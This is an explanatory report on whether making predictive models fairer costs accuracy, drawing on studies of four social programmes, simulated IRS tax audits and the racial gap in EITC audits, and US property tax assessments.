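Cofone also suggests that a fairness constraint may do little harm when the predicted variable is only a noisy measure of the real goal. But if the noise is random, the true loss of accuracy is larger than the measured loss. Suppose a fifth of labels are wrong, regardless of who the person is. A model that is right about 90% of people will match 74% of the labels, and one that is right about 85% will match 71%. The measured loss is then 3 points when the true loss is 5.

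The argument is stronger when the labels are biased, and Blum and Stangl's proof supports it under certain conditions. Even then, a fairness constraint may correct too little or too much, as Cofone notes.

Cofone considers real tradeoffs uncommon but doesn't count them. For some organisations, the variable a model predicts is the one they need. A model that predicts costs could suit an insurer setting aside money for next year's claims but be wrong for a hospital choosing patients for extra care, which needs to predict illness. A lender earns money when borrowers repay, so it needs to predict repayment itself. Cofone gives credit scoring as another possible exception, because equal approval rates can lead to more defaults if reliable financial information strongly predicts repayment.

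## Tests on the records of four public programmes

Most benchmark datasets aren't tied to a decision, so researchers can't use them to measure what an organisation that has to act on a model would give up for greater fairness. Rodolfa and colleagues used the records of four programmes that had more people in need than places. Three of the programmes were run by governments the researchers were already working with.

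### The programmes

| Programme | What the model predicts | Places | Share with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 people in four months | 12% | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious violation within a year | 500 properties | 43% | Neighbourhoods with a median income above and below $55,000 |
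| School support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 students | 25% | Students much older than their classmates, and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 projects in two months | 24% | Schools with high poverty, and others |

Places were scarce. El Salvador's list covered the state of San Salvador, which had about 300,000 students a year. If a quarter of them were going to leave, even a perfect list of 10,000 would have reached only 13% of those who needed help.

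In the three government projects, each agency's resources determined the number of places, and its priorities shaped the choice of outcome and groups. El Salvador's education ministry was concerned about gender, age and the urban-rural divide. The researchers concentrated on age because their first models showed large gaps between age groups. Since all four programmes offer help, the researchers used recall as the fairness metric, and they measured accuracy by precision.

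The crowdfunding case used data that DonorsChoose, a charity whose website lets teachers ask the public for classroom money, had released for a competition in 2014. The researchers did not work in partnership with the charity. They imagined a service that could advise 1,000 struggling projects, and chose its size, outcome and groups themselves. They included this case because the government records are confidential and they wanted others to be able to repeat at least one of the analyses.

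### Equal recall with a fixed number of places

Suppose a programme has 100 places, with 200 people in need in group A and 100 in group B. The model gives its 100 highest scores to 77 people in group A, 70 of them in need, and 23 people in group B, 20 of them in need. Recall is 35% in group A and 20% in group B.

To equalise recall, the programme raises the threshold for group A and lowers it for group B, keeping the total at 100 places. If 10 of the 11 people who lose a place are in need, and 10 of the 11 who gain one are too, recall becomes 30% in both groups and the programme still reaches 90 people in need.

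The result is worse if the people next in line in group B are less often in need. If only 5 of the next 22 are in need, for example, the programme has to move 22 places to equalise recall, and it loses 20 people in need from group A to gain 5 from group B.

| List | Places, A and B | People in need reached, A and B | Recall, A and B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 77, 23 | 70, 20 | 35%, 20% | 90% |
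| Equal recall, next in line usually in need | 66, 34 | 60, 30 | 30%, 30% | 90% |
| Equal recall, next in line seldom in need | 55, 45 | 50, 25 | 25%, 25% | 75% |

As the single-threshold theorem implies, a swap costs almost nothing when the two people are about equally likely to be in need.

The researchers find the right split using past records, which show who turned out to be in need. They rank each group by score and work down the list, noting the recall at each point, which is the share of the group's people in need reached so far. Then they merge the rankings in order of recall and take the first 100 people. Recall never falls as a list gets longer, so apart from ties there is only one solution.

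A programme has to choose people before it knows who will be in need, so a split that worked on last year's records may fail on this year's. Rodolfa and colleagues tested for this by keeping their data in order of time:

1. They trained many models on records up to a certain date.
2. They used the next period to choose a model and work out how many places each group should get.
3. They retrained the model with that period included, drew up a list for a later period with the same number of places for each group, and measured precision and recall there.
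4. They moved all the dates forward and repeated the process.

This gave them ten test periods each for Johnson County and crowdfunding, nine for San Jose and five for El Salvador.

### What happened to precision

Without adjustment, the models had large disparities in all four programmes. In Johnson County, recall was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. The size of these gaps is uncertain. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) studied the same four programmes in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* and put the gaps at 30% to 100%.

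Separate thresholds removed most or all of the disparity on later data, and average precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. The p-values for the change in average precision were 0.84 in Johnson County, 0.47 in San Jose, 0.71 in El Salvador and 0.83 for crowdfunding.

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. High values like these mean that the data are compatible with no loss of precision, but they may also be compatible with a real loss. For example, if an agency had five test periods, as El Salvador did, and the change in precision varied between them with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 3.7 even if the average change were zero.

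The size of the change is more informative than the p-values. One percentage point of precision is five people on a list of 500 and 100 students on a list of 10,000. Rodolfa and colleagues call differences smaller than one point negligible, but a ministry with the longer list might disagree.

In Johnson County they also adjusted every model they had trained, good and bad, and compared the results for a single year. Precision fell by 0.06 points on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so precision rose for some models and fell for others. It can rise because a model's scores are only estimates, so the people who gain places may turn out to be in need more often than those who lose them.

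The adjustment equalised recall less reliably for small groups. In Johnson County the ratio between white and Black people's recall stayed close to one, but the ratio for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each period's records, varied much more. Choosing the best model for each group separately did not improve precision and was worse at equalising recall for Hispanic people, probably because a model can look good by luck on so few records.

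*Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, did report a small loss of precision. It describes a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which wanted to prepare social service plans for 150 people likely to face new misdemeanour cases. The 150 people with the highest scores included too few Hispanic people relative to need. Equalising recall lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct selections to 106. The office could instead have kept all 150 people and added others from the groups with lower recall, but it would have needed extra staff time to prepare the resulting 218 plans.

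In the university announcement *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, Aupperlee (2021) quotes Ghani as saying of fairness and accuracy, "You actually can get both." The tests on the four programmes are good evidence against the belief that the loss of accuracy must be large. They don't contradict the proofs, which allow the loss to be zero or too small to measure.

### Other fixes on the same records

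Lamba and colleagues tried several other fairness methods on the four programmes, and most did badly.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the protected attribute, such as race, from the data | Reduced the disparity in two programmes, made no difference in San Jose and made it slightly worse in Johnson County |
| Changing the mix of training records | Helped in El Salvador and crowdfunding with some settings, but not in the other two |
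| Adding a fairness constraint to training | Reduced the disparity slightly in three programmes and made it worse in El Salvador |
| Choosing a fairer model from those already trained | Removed the disparity in crowdfunding but lost nearly half the precision; failed in San Jose |
| Separate thresholds | Removed most or all of the disparity in all four, with almost no loss of precision |

Setting separate thresholds for each group on the crowdfunding records shows that most of the accuracy lost in making predictions fairer came from choosing only among existing models. An analyst who had used only that method would have found a steep tradeoff and might have blamed the prediction problem.

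The constraint in training failed because it equalised recall at a cut-off score of 50%, whereas the programmes selected a fixed number of people from the top of the ranking. Equal recall at one cut-off doesn't guarantee equal recall at another. Lamba and colleagues therefore see the result as a mismatch between the method and this kind of programme, and don't conclude that constraints in training are generally useless.

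Separate thresholds did well here even though they are a single-stage intervention that leaves the data, the label and the model unchanged. This complicates the criticism of such interventions. Black and colleagues' warning about fixes at the wrong step still fits the crowdfunding result, but a team can't use the number of steps a fix changes to predict how much accuracy it will lose. Thresholds probably did well because they act directly on the list, which is where the programme makes its decision.

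But they can't correct a bad label. In Johnson County, equal recall means reaching the same share of the people in each group who return to jail, and this may not reach the same share of those who need mental health care.

### When the cost should grow

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the cost was so low, but they didn't set out to test either of them thoroughly.

One is scarcity, because a programme that can help only a few people selects from the top of the ranking, where people in need are common on both sides of the threshold. A programme with more places has to select from further down, where a smaller share of people are in need, so equalising recall may require many more swaps. The number of swaps can't keep rising with the number of places, because a programme with room for everybody has 100% recall in every group and needs none.

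The evidence is mixed on whether the tradeoff depends on how scarce resources are. When the researchers varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision was essentially the same with and without the fairness adjustment at every size they tried. But *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) reports that the amount of available resources strongly affects how much performance is lost by making a model fairer.

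The other reason is that the models predicted need about equally well for each group, at least near the top of the ranking. If the available features predict need much less accurately for one group, its recall will start lower, and to raise it the programme will have to give places to many people who don't need them.

Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that this second problem can be severe even when places are scarce. Suppose a programme has 100 places for two groups of 1,000 people, each with 100 in need. In group A, 90% of the people the model selects are in need. In group B the model does no better than chance, so only 10% of those it selects are. Giving every place to group A reaches 90 people in need. To equalise recall, the programme must give 10 places to group A and 90 to group B, which reaches nine people in need in each group, or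 18 in total. If each group had 10,000 people and still only 100 in need, equalising recall would reduce the total to about two.

They propose a looser requirement, which compares how many people a programme reaches in each group with how many it could have reached by giving that group every place. In the example, those maximums are 90 for group A and 10 for group B. Splitting the places equally reaches 45 and 5 people, half of each maximum. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two groups, this rule always preserves at least half of the correct selections. But recall in the example would be 45% in group A and 5% in group B, and many people in group B would not call that fair.

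### Using group membership in the decision

Separate thresholds require the programme to know each person's group and use it when allocating places. Ghani's slides on this research, *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, list estimated group membership as a question for future work. US law also restricts separate thresholds in hiring and lending, as Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) note in *Operationalizing Fairness*.

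There is a moral objection too. Two people with the same score can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. In the 100-place example, 11 people in group A lose places they would have had under a single threshold.

In the Los Angeles paper, Rodolfa and colleagues reply that other ways of making a list fairer have the same effect, but hide it. If an agency replaces its most accurate model with a fairer, less accurate one, some people who would have received help won't get it. The agency had the information to see that they were at high risk and chose not to use it. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the fairer model but objects to separate thresholds. It won't persuade someone who thinks race should never enter the decision, and it doesn't apply when a fairer model is also more accurate for everyone.

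### Later results in the field

A four-month field trial in San Jose in 2017 confirmed that the housing model could predict violations. Johnson County ran a randomised trial, which Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) describe in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. From May 2019, the county's outreach team received a monthly list of 100 people drawn from high, medium and low levels of predicted risk. Similar people in a control group received only the usual services.

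The predictions held up, with 51% of the high-risk control group returning to jail within a year, far more than in the other two groups. The benefits of outreach were less clear. Among high-risk people, it raised the share who used the county's mental health services by 10.8 points, from 16%. The share who returned to jail fell by an estimated 3.7 points, with a p-value of 0.41, so the result is consistent with either a useful reduction or none. The pandemic disrupted policing and outreach during the follow-up year. The paper also gives two different sizes for the high-risk sample, 508 and 1,009.

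The trial also bears on the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. The model worked about equally well for white, Black and Hispanic people at the top of the ranking, but it worked less well for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. Equalising recall would therefore probably reduce accuracy more if the county moved its outreach to people at medium risk. The county had little reason to make that change, since the effects in the trial were largest and most consistent among people at high risk.

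Johnson County did not equalise recall during the trial. The researchers planned to add that step when the model went into regular use, so their evidence that it barely reduces accuracy still comes from past records. The Los Angeles project, the comparison of methods and the Johnson County trial share several researchers with the original study, so none of them is an independent replication.

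## Simulated tax audits: changing what the model predicts

Lamba and colleagues varied the data, training and thresholds in their four programmes but kept each programme's label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. Researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) simulated tax audits using models with different labels, then compared whom each model would select and how much unpaid tax those audits would find.

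### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

Americans calculate their own income tax and report it on a yearly return, and the IRS audits about one return in 200. It chooses which returns to audit mainly with scoring models, which have historically estimated how likely a taxpayer is to have underreported, and it also uses automatic rules and tips. It keeps the details secret. About 70% of audits take place by mail. The IRS asks for proof of something on the return and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. It often holds back the refund until the audit is over, which is hardest on people with little money.

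These audits can't show how a different model would do, because they cover only returns the IRS already suspected. But the IRS also audits a small random sample of returns each year, checking almost every line. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 71,900 of these research audits from 2010 to 2014. They knew what each audit had found, so they could have any model choose returns from the sample and then add up the unpaid tax on those returns. The test is fair to every model, though even research audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

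Underreporting becomes more common as income rises, and the average amount underreported is largest in the top tenth of earners. Yet among people with 2014 incomes of up to $1 million, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone except those close to $1 million. Black and colleagues judged these audit rates by vertical equity, the principle that people in different circumstances should be treated in appropriately different ways. Smith and colleagues apply this principle to property tax, while Black and colleagues took it to mean that audit rates should rise with income.

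The researchers trained their models on 75% of the sample and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked the returns, and they "audited" the top 0.644%, the average audit rate in those years. That is about 1.1 million audits nationally. They counted an audit as finding nothing if the taxpayer had underreported by $200 or less.

| Model | What it predicts | Tax found | Audits that find nothing | Cost of audits |
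|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Whether the taxpayer misreported | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest with demographic parity | Whether | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | $0.07 billion |
| Random forest with equal opportunity | Whether | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $0.15 billion |
| Random forest with equalized odds | Whether | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | $0.15 billion |
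| Random forest, audit rate can't fall as income rises | Whether | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | $0.10 billion |
| Random forest | How much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | – | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can be trained to predict either whether a taxpayer misreported or by how much. When it predicts whether they misreported, 96.5% of the taxpayers it selects did so, but most of those selected have lower-middle or middle incomes and none are in the top fifth. When it predicts the amount, the audits find more than three times as much tax. They also shift towards high incomes, roughly where an auditor with perfect knowledge would look, even though the model has no fairness constraint.

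### Why the target matters so much

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of these two taxpayers.

| | Taxpayer A, low income | Taxpayer B, high income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misreport | 95% | 60% |
| Unpaid tax if there is one | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $1,900 | $12,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25 | $400 |
| Expected unpaid tax per dollar of cost | $76 | $30 |

A model that predicts whether someone misreported ranks A first, because it counts a small mistake as much as a large one, while a model that predicts the amount ranks B first. The first model does worse on revenue because it doesn't predict the amount, and making it better at detecting misreporting doesn't fix that. In the simulation, the random forest had far fewer fruitless audits than the simple linear model but found only half as much tax.

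Auditing B is also more likely to find nothing. Across 1.1 million audits, the switch to predicting amounts raises the number that find nothing from about 39,000 to about 262,000, so precision falls from 96.5% to 76.7%. The switch therefore shows a large tradeoff between accuracy and vertical equity if we measure accuracy by precision, but a gain in both if we measure it by tax found.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The linear model is the closest of these to the method the IRS has traditionally used, and it already audits high earners more often than low earners. Predicting the amount finds 68% more tax than the linear model does, not three times as much. The linear model's results also suggest that the high audit rate for low earners in 2014 came from policy and other parts of the selection process.

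Black and colleagues also kept the yes-or-no prediction but raised the $200 cut-off that defines a misreport. A cut-off of $1,000 changed little, and $5,000 pushed audits further towards low incomes. At $10,000, the random forest picked high earners almost exclusively and found $10.1 billion, but 64% of its audits counted as finding nothing. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper's table for this test lists more revenue after costs than before them.

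### A constraint on the wrong list

Imposing equalized odds on the model lowered the tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion, but the audits it selected still did not satisfy equalized odds, so the drop is not clear evidence of a steep tradeoff.

The researchers had a good reason to try it. If two income groups are the same size and equalized odds holds, then

difference in audits = (recall − false positive rate) × difference in number of misreporters.

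If misreporters are more likely than honest taxpayers to be audited, the group with more misreporters gets more audits. Since misreporting rises with income, audit rates should rise too.

But the training method applies the constraint to everyone the model labels as a misreporter, while the IRS audits only the top 0.644%. Across the full set of predictions on the training data, recall was between 98% and 100% in every tenth of the income distribution. Counting only the returns the model would select for audit, recall ranged from 0.6% to 2.2% across the tenths. That is narrower than the ordinary random forest's range of zero to 4.5%, but still far from equal. Lamba and colleagues had the same mismatch when they constrained recall at a score of 50%. The lost $2.5 billion is the cost of this training method and is poor evidence of what equalized odds would cost.

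Adjusting the group thresholds afterwards worked no better. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, it did not change the audit list, because the standard technique rarely changes a model's most confident predictions.

A constraint applied directly to the audit list lost much less tax. When Black and colleagues required that audit rates never fall as income rises, the tax found dropped by only $50 million, or 1.6%. This agrees with the results from the four public programmes, where choosing thresholds for the final list reduced accuracy very little. The gain in fairness was modest, though, because every income tenth from the fourth upwards had the same audit rate, the minimum that the rule allowed for high earners. Changing the label did much more for both fairness and the amount of tax found.

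### When money is the limit

All the comparisons so far fix the number of audits. An agency may instead have a fixed budget, which it would spend best by ranking returns by expected tax per dollar of audit cost and working down the list until the money runs out. This ranking puts A first again in the two-taxpayer example.

Black and colleagues gave each model a budget of $125 million, their estimate of the average yearly cost of audits from 2010 to 2014. Audits in the top tenth can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest, so every model picked low-income taxpayers almost exclusively. The random forest that predicts amounts found $21.1 billion, about twice as much as in the earlier simulation, for a quarter of the cost. Vertical equity and revenue, which had risen together under a fixed number of audits, conflict under a fixed budget.

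The same model did badly when audit costs were ignored. Using it to spend the $125 million on the audits with the largest expected amounts found only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the random forest that predicts whether someone misreported.

This may help explain what the IRS does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the agency says that limited resources have forced it to focus on simple, cheap audits, such as those done by mail. But mail audits are cheap partly because the IRS rules against taxpayers who don't reply. In one study that Black and colleagues cite, up to 75% of mail audits of a tax credit for low-paid workers went against the taxpayer because the mail was undeliverable or the taxpayer replied inadequately or not at all. The $21.1 billion figure is also probably too high, because it combines the amounts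 found in thorough research audits with the cost of ordinary audits, which check less.

### Race and the choice of target

The credit in that study is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays low- and middle-income workers, with larger payments for those with children. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues traced most of a large racial disparity in audits to people who claim the credit.

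The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then used two methods to estimate audit rates by race from these probabilities. To see how the methods differ in a simplified case, suppose there are two neighbourhoods of equal size, and the IRS audits 1.2% of people in the one that is 80% Black and 0.6% in the one that is 20% Black.

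One method assumes that everyone in a neighbourhood has the same chance of an audit, which gives rates of 1.08% for Black people and 0.72% for others, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. That gap is too small if the IRS audits Black people more often than their neighbours. The other method draws a straight line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extends it to places that are entirely Black or entirely non-Black, which gives rates of 1.4% and 0.4%, a gap of 1 percentage point. That gap is too large if something besides race, such as poverty, also raises audit rates in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

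Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter files, in which people had stated their race, and found both kinds of error in the expected direction. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates. Using 148 million returns for 2014, they concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower figure corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others.

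Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but in the main analysis this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers. More than two-thirds of the gap arises because the IRS audits Black EITC claimants more often than other EITC claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Computers pick most EITC audits without using race. Differences in unpaid tax don't explain the gap either, since the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported by similar amounts.

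To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the research audits to simulate audits based on models with different prediction targets. One model predicted how much a claimant had overclaimed in credits, which is what the main IRS program for auditing EITC returns is meant to find. Another predicted all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income. In every row of the table, 1.45% of claimants are audited, the same share the IRS audited in 2014. The table's audit rates come from the method that gives the smaller gap.

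| How returns are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average unpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

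Changing the target to total underreporting raises the tax found per audit by 71% and reverses the disparity. The two targets lead auditors to different kinds of mistake. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, such as one who lived elsewhere for half the year. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others wrongly claimed a dependant. They suggest lower marriage rates are part of the reason, because someone living with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child.

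No one can overclaim more than the maximum EITC, which was $6,143 in 2014, but there is no such limit on how much business income someone can hide. Some claimants earn too much to qualify but hide enough income to appear eligible, and those who hide the most are disproportionately non-Black. Choosing what the audit model predicts is similar to a hospital choosing whether to predict spending or illness.

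The model that predicts total underreporting would reverse the disparity, with other claimants facing nearly four times the audit rate of Black claimants. Someone who wants audits to follow the largest amounts of unpaid tax may accept that, but the model would still miss demographic parity by 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 points for the actual system. Elzayn and colleagues recommend moving "at least in part" towards total underreporting.

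Prediction errors also contribute to the disparity. An auditor who knew the true credit overclaims would still audit Black claimants more often, by 1.1 points, but the gap grows to 1.75 points when a model has to predict the overclaims. One likely reason is missing data. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and these records more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer claiming the child is Black. Better records might shrink this part of the gap without reducing accuracy.

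Within this population, predicting the size of a credit overclaim rather than its probability made little difference. Switching from probabilities to amounts, which mattered so much for income, is therefore not a general remedy. For race, the important choice was which kind of unpaid tax the model predicted.

### The cost of harder audits

Switching to the new target would require different auditors. EITC returns with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70 to audit, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The switch would raise the share of these more expensive audits from 3% to 93% and increase the total cost roughly tenfold.

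With about 410,000 EITC audits a year, the figures imply that the IRS would spend roughly $130 million more and find roughly $1.7 billion more in unpaid tax. But that assumes it can hire enough qualified people. With its existing staff, each business audit would replace about 16 simple ones, and the total tax found could fall. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the agency would probably have to do fewer EITC audits at first. When they simulated keeping business audits at their current share, the total-underreporting model picked more Black taxpayers than before, though still fewer than the credit model.

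### What the simulations leave out

Audits are meant to discourage cheating as well as catch it, and neither study estimates how taxpayers would respond if the IRS chose audits differently. If the IRS stopped checking small credit claims, more people might make false ones. If it concentrated on business income, some people might report more of it or hide it better. The simulations also use the amounts auditors said people owed, which can differ from what the government collects because some people win appeals or don't pay.

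A yearly budget in dollars only roughly represents staffing, because a shortage of experienced auditors can matter more than a shortage of money. The simulations also leave out the time, expense and worry that an audit causes a taxpayer. Black and colleagues tested their models on a random quarter of returns from the same years, so unlike Rodolfa and colleagues, they didn't check whether the gains would last into later years. Because the IRS keeps its models secret, the simulations can only approximate its decisions.

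### What the IRS has changed

The head of the IRS acknowledged the racial disparity in 2023. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), shows that the agency opened 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before, while the same division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The shift probably narrowed the overall racial gap, since so much of the gap came from EITC audits, but it wouldn't by itself make selection among EITC claimants more even.

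The IRS also introduced a new scoring model for EITC returns in 2024 and planned two pilots. One would test a machine-learning model against the existing system for checking eligibility. The other, which began in August 2024, uses a model to choose returns for mail audits of business expenses. It follows up Elzayn and colleagues' finding, and if mail audits can replace more expensive ones, auditing these returns will cost less than they estimated. The agency also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents. This improved the records most for mothers, but details are still missing more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

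When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had no results on whether any of these changes had reduced the disparity, and it had set no target. An advisory subcommittee called the changes promising in a letter (Treasury Department, 2024) but said it had been unable to assess them thoroughly.

The agency's measure of success was another obstacle. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the IRS judged its main system for selecting these returns mostly by how few audits ended without a change. A model can score well on this measure by finding likely mistakes, however small. The measure also counts an unanswered letter as a success, and IRS research had found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. GAO recommended excluding unanswered letters from the calculation and considering revenue too. The IRS said in January 2025 that it had begun to review revenue,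 but GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open.

Since then, the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for harder audits. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the inspector general's figures in CFO Brew. The IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. At a March 2026 event (transcript in Brookings, 2026), a former IRS official recalled that earlier cuts had shifted audits towards people with lower incomes, because those audits are easier and can be done by mail.

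Pressure to pursue credit claims is also growing. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the share of refundable credits paid out improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. The Treasury's advisory subcommittee had found that outside pressure over such payments influenced how IRS staff originally set the audit algorithms.

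## Property tax assessments: 26 million sales compared with current practice

Property tax allows a closer comparison with current practice than tax audits do. Counties record a value for every home they tax, and when a home sells, its price roughly shows how far off that value was. Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties, to test whether more accurate values would also make the tax fairer.

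### How counties value homes

Counties generally tax a home in proportion to its market value, the price it would sell for between strangers. Most homes don't sell in a given year, so an official called an assessor has to estimate that price. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used a statistical model to do this. The others mostly relied on tables that give a value for each extra bedroom or square foot, or picked similar homes by hand. Their most common reason for not using a model was that their current methods worked at least as well, though most research has found otherwise.

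Buyers tour a home and pay for an inspection, but assessors usually have only its exterior and its building permits. Suppose two houses on the same street are the same size and age. One has a new kitchen and sells for $250,000, and the other has a leaking roof and sells for $150,000. The assessor's records are identical, so the county values both at the average, $200,000. With a 2% tax, each owner pays $4,000, which is 1.6% of the price of the better house and 2.7% of the price of the worse one. When assessors have fewer relevant facts, their estimates bunch closer to the average and the owners of cheap homes overpay by more.

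A property tax is regressive if it takes a larger share of home value from the owners of cheaper homes. Such a tax violates vertical equity, the principle that Black and colleagues applied to tax audits. *Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) used millions of sales to show that American assessments are typically regressive.

Assessments can also be unfair for reasons other than sparse data. Seventeen states cap how fast an assessment can rise, which favours people whose homes have gained the most value. In 1966, after Black residents of Edwards, Mississippi, organised boycotts, the local assessor raised the assessed values of Black-owned homes ten times as much as those of white-owned homes. But Smith and colleagues think that poor data and simple models are now the main cause of unfairness. If they are right, better estimates should usually make the tax fairer.

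### Three measures of regressivity

Smith and colleagues use three measures, all of which compare assessed values with sale prices. The ratio in this table is a home's assessed value divided by its sale price.

| Measure | Calculation | Regressive if |
|---|---|---|
| Log coefficient | The slope of a straight line relating the logarithm of the ratio to the logarithm of the sale price | Significantly below 0 |
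| Suits index | Rank homes by price and plot the running share of total assessed value against the running share of total sale price. Divide the area under this curve by the area under a proportional tax's straight line, and subtract the result from 1 | Significantly below 0 |
| Price-related differential (PRD) | The average ratio, divided by total assessed value over total sale price | Above 1.03 |

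A log coefficient of −0.1 means the ratio falls by about 7% each time the price doubles. The PRD compares an average that counts every home equally with one that gives expensive homes more weight.

The main measure of accuracy is the average gap between assessed value and sale price, as a percentage of the price. Without exemptions, this is also the average percentage gap between the tax rate owners actually pay and the legal rate.

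Perfectly accurate assessments are also proportional to home values, so fairness here doesn't conflict with accuracy by definition, unlike demographic parity when base rates differ. But correcting an assessment can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose a county assesses homes worth $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 at $130,000, $200,000 and $480,000. The owner of the most expensive home appeals, and the county cuts its assessment to $400,000.

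| | Before the appeal | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Log coefficient | −0.058 | −0.189 |
| Suits index | 0.011 | −0.035 |
| PRD | 1.008 | 1.055 |

The appeal removes an error, but the owner of the cheapest home still pays 30% too much and is now the only one overpaying. All three measures get worse. They also give conflicting results for the original assessments, which look slightly regressive by the log coefficient, slightly progressive by the Suits index and acceptable by the PRD.

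Real appeals often work this way because owners of expensive homes have more tax at stake and more money to spend on contesting their assessments. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by price appealed at four times the rate of owners in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023.

### How error and regressivity are linked

Let s be the logarithm of a home's sale price and a the logarithm of its assessed value. The logarithm of the ratio is a − s, so the log coefficient is

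cov(a − s, s) ÷ var(s) = cov(a, s) ÷ var(s) − 1,

where var(s) is the variance of s, a measure of its spread, and cov(a, s) is the covariance, which measures how far a and s move together. The average squared error in logarithms is

MSE = var(a) + var(s) − 2 cov(a, s) + bias²,

where the bias is the average of a minus the average of s. Solving for the covariance and substituting it into the line above gives

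log coefficient = (var(a) − var(s) + bias² − MSE) ÷ (2 var(s)).

Sale prices stay the same when a county changes its model, so

change in log coefficient = (change in var(a) + change in bias² − change in MSE) ÷ (2 var(s)).

Lower error therefore makes assessments fairer unless the assessed values also become less spread out or less biased. In the example, the appeal lowers the MSE from 0.034 to 0.023, which on its own would raise the log coefficient. But it also lowers the variance of the assessed values from 0.295 to 0.214, which reduces the coefficient by much more.

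The formula in Smith and colleagues' main text has the sign of the bias term reversed. In their appendix, they derive the covariance correctly but make the same mistake when they subtract one model from the other. The error is clear if a county raises every assessment by 10%. The log coefficient can't change, because every ratio rises by the same proportion. The MSE and bias² change by the same amount, so their effects cancel only if they have opposite signs in the formula. The printed formula also omits the division by var(s), which affects the size of the result but not its direction. Neither mistake affects the paper's conclusion that accuracy gains can go with either more or less fairness, because Smith and colleagues hold the bias constant when they argue for it.

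### Three comparisons

Smith and colleagues began with counties' existing assessments, which were regressive in 98% of counties by the log coefficient. Counties with smaller percentage errors tended to have less regressive assessments on all three measures. This correlation fits the idea that better assessment is fairer, but it can't show what would happen if a particular county improved its methods. Counties with smaller errors also tended to have larger populations, higher prices and more sales, any of which might separately affect regressivity.

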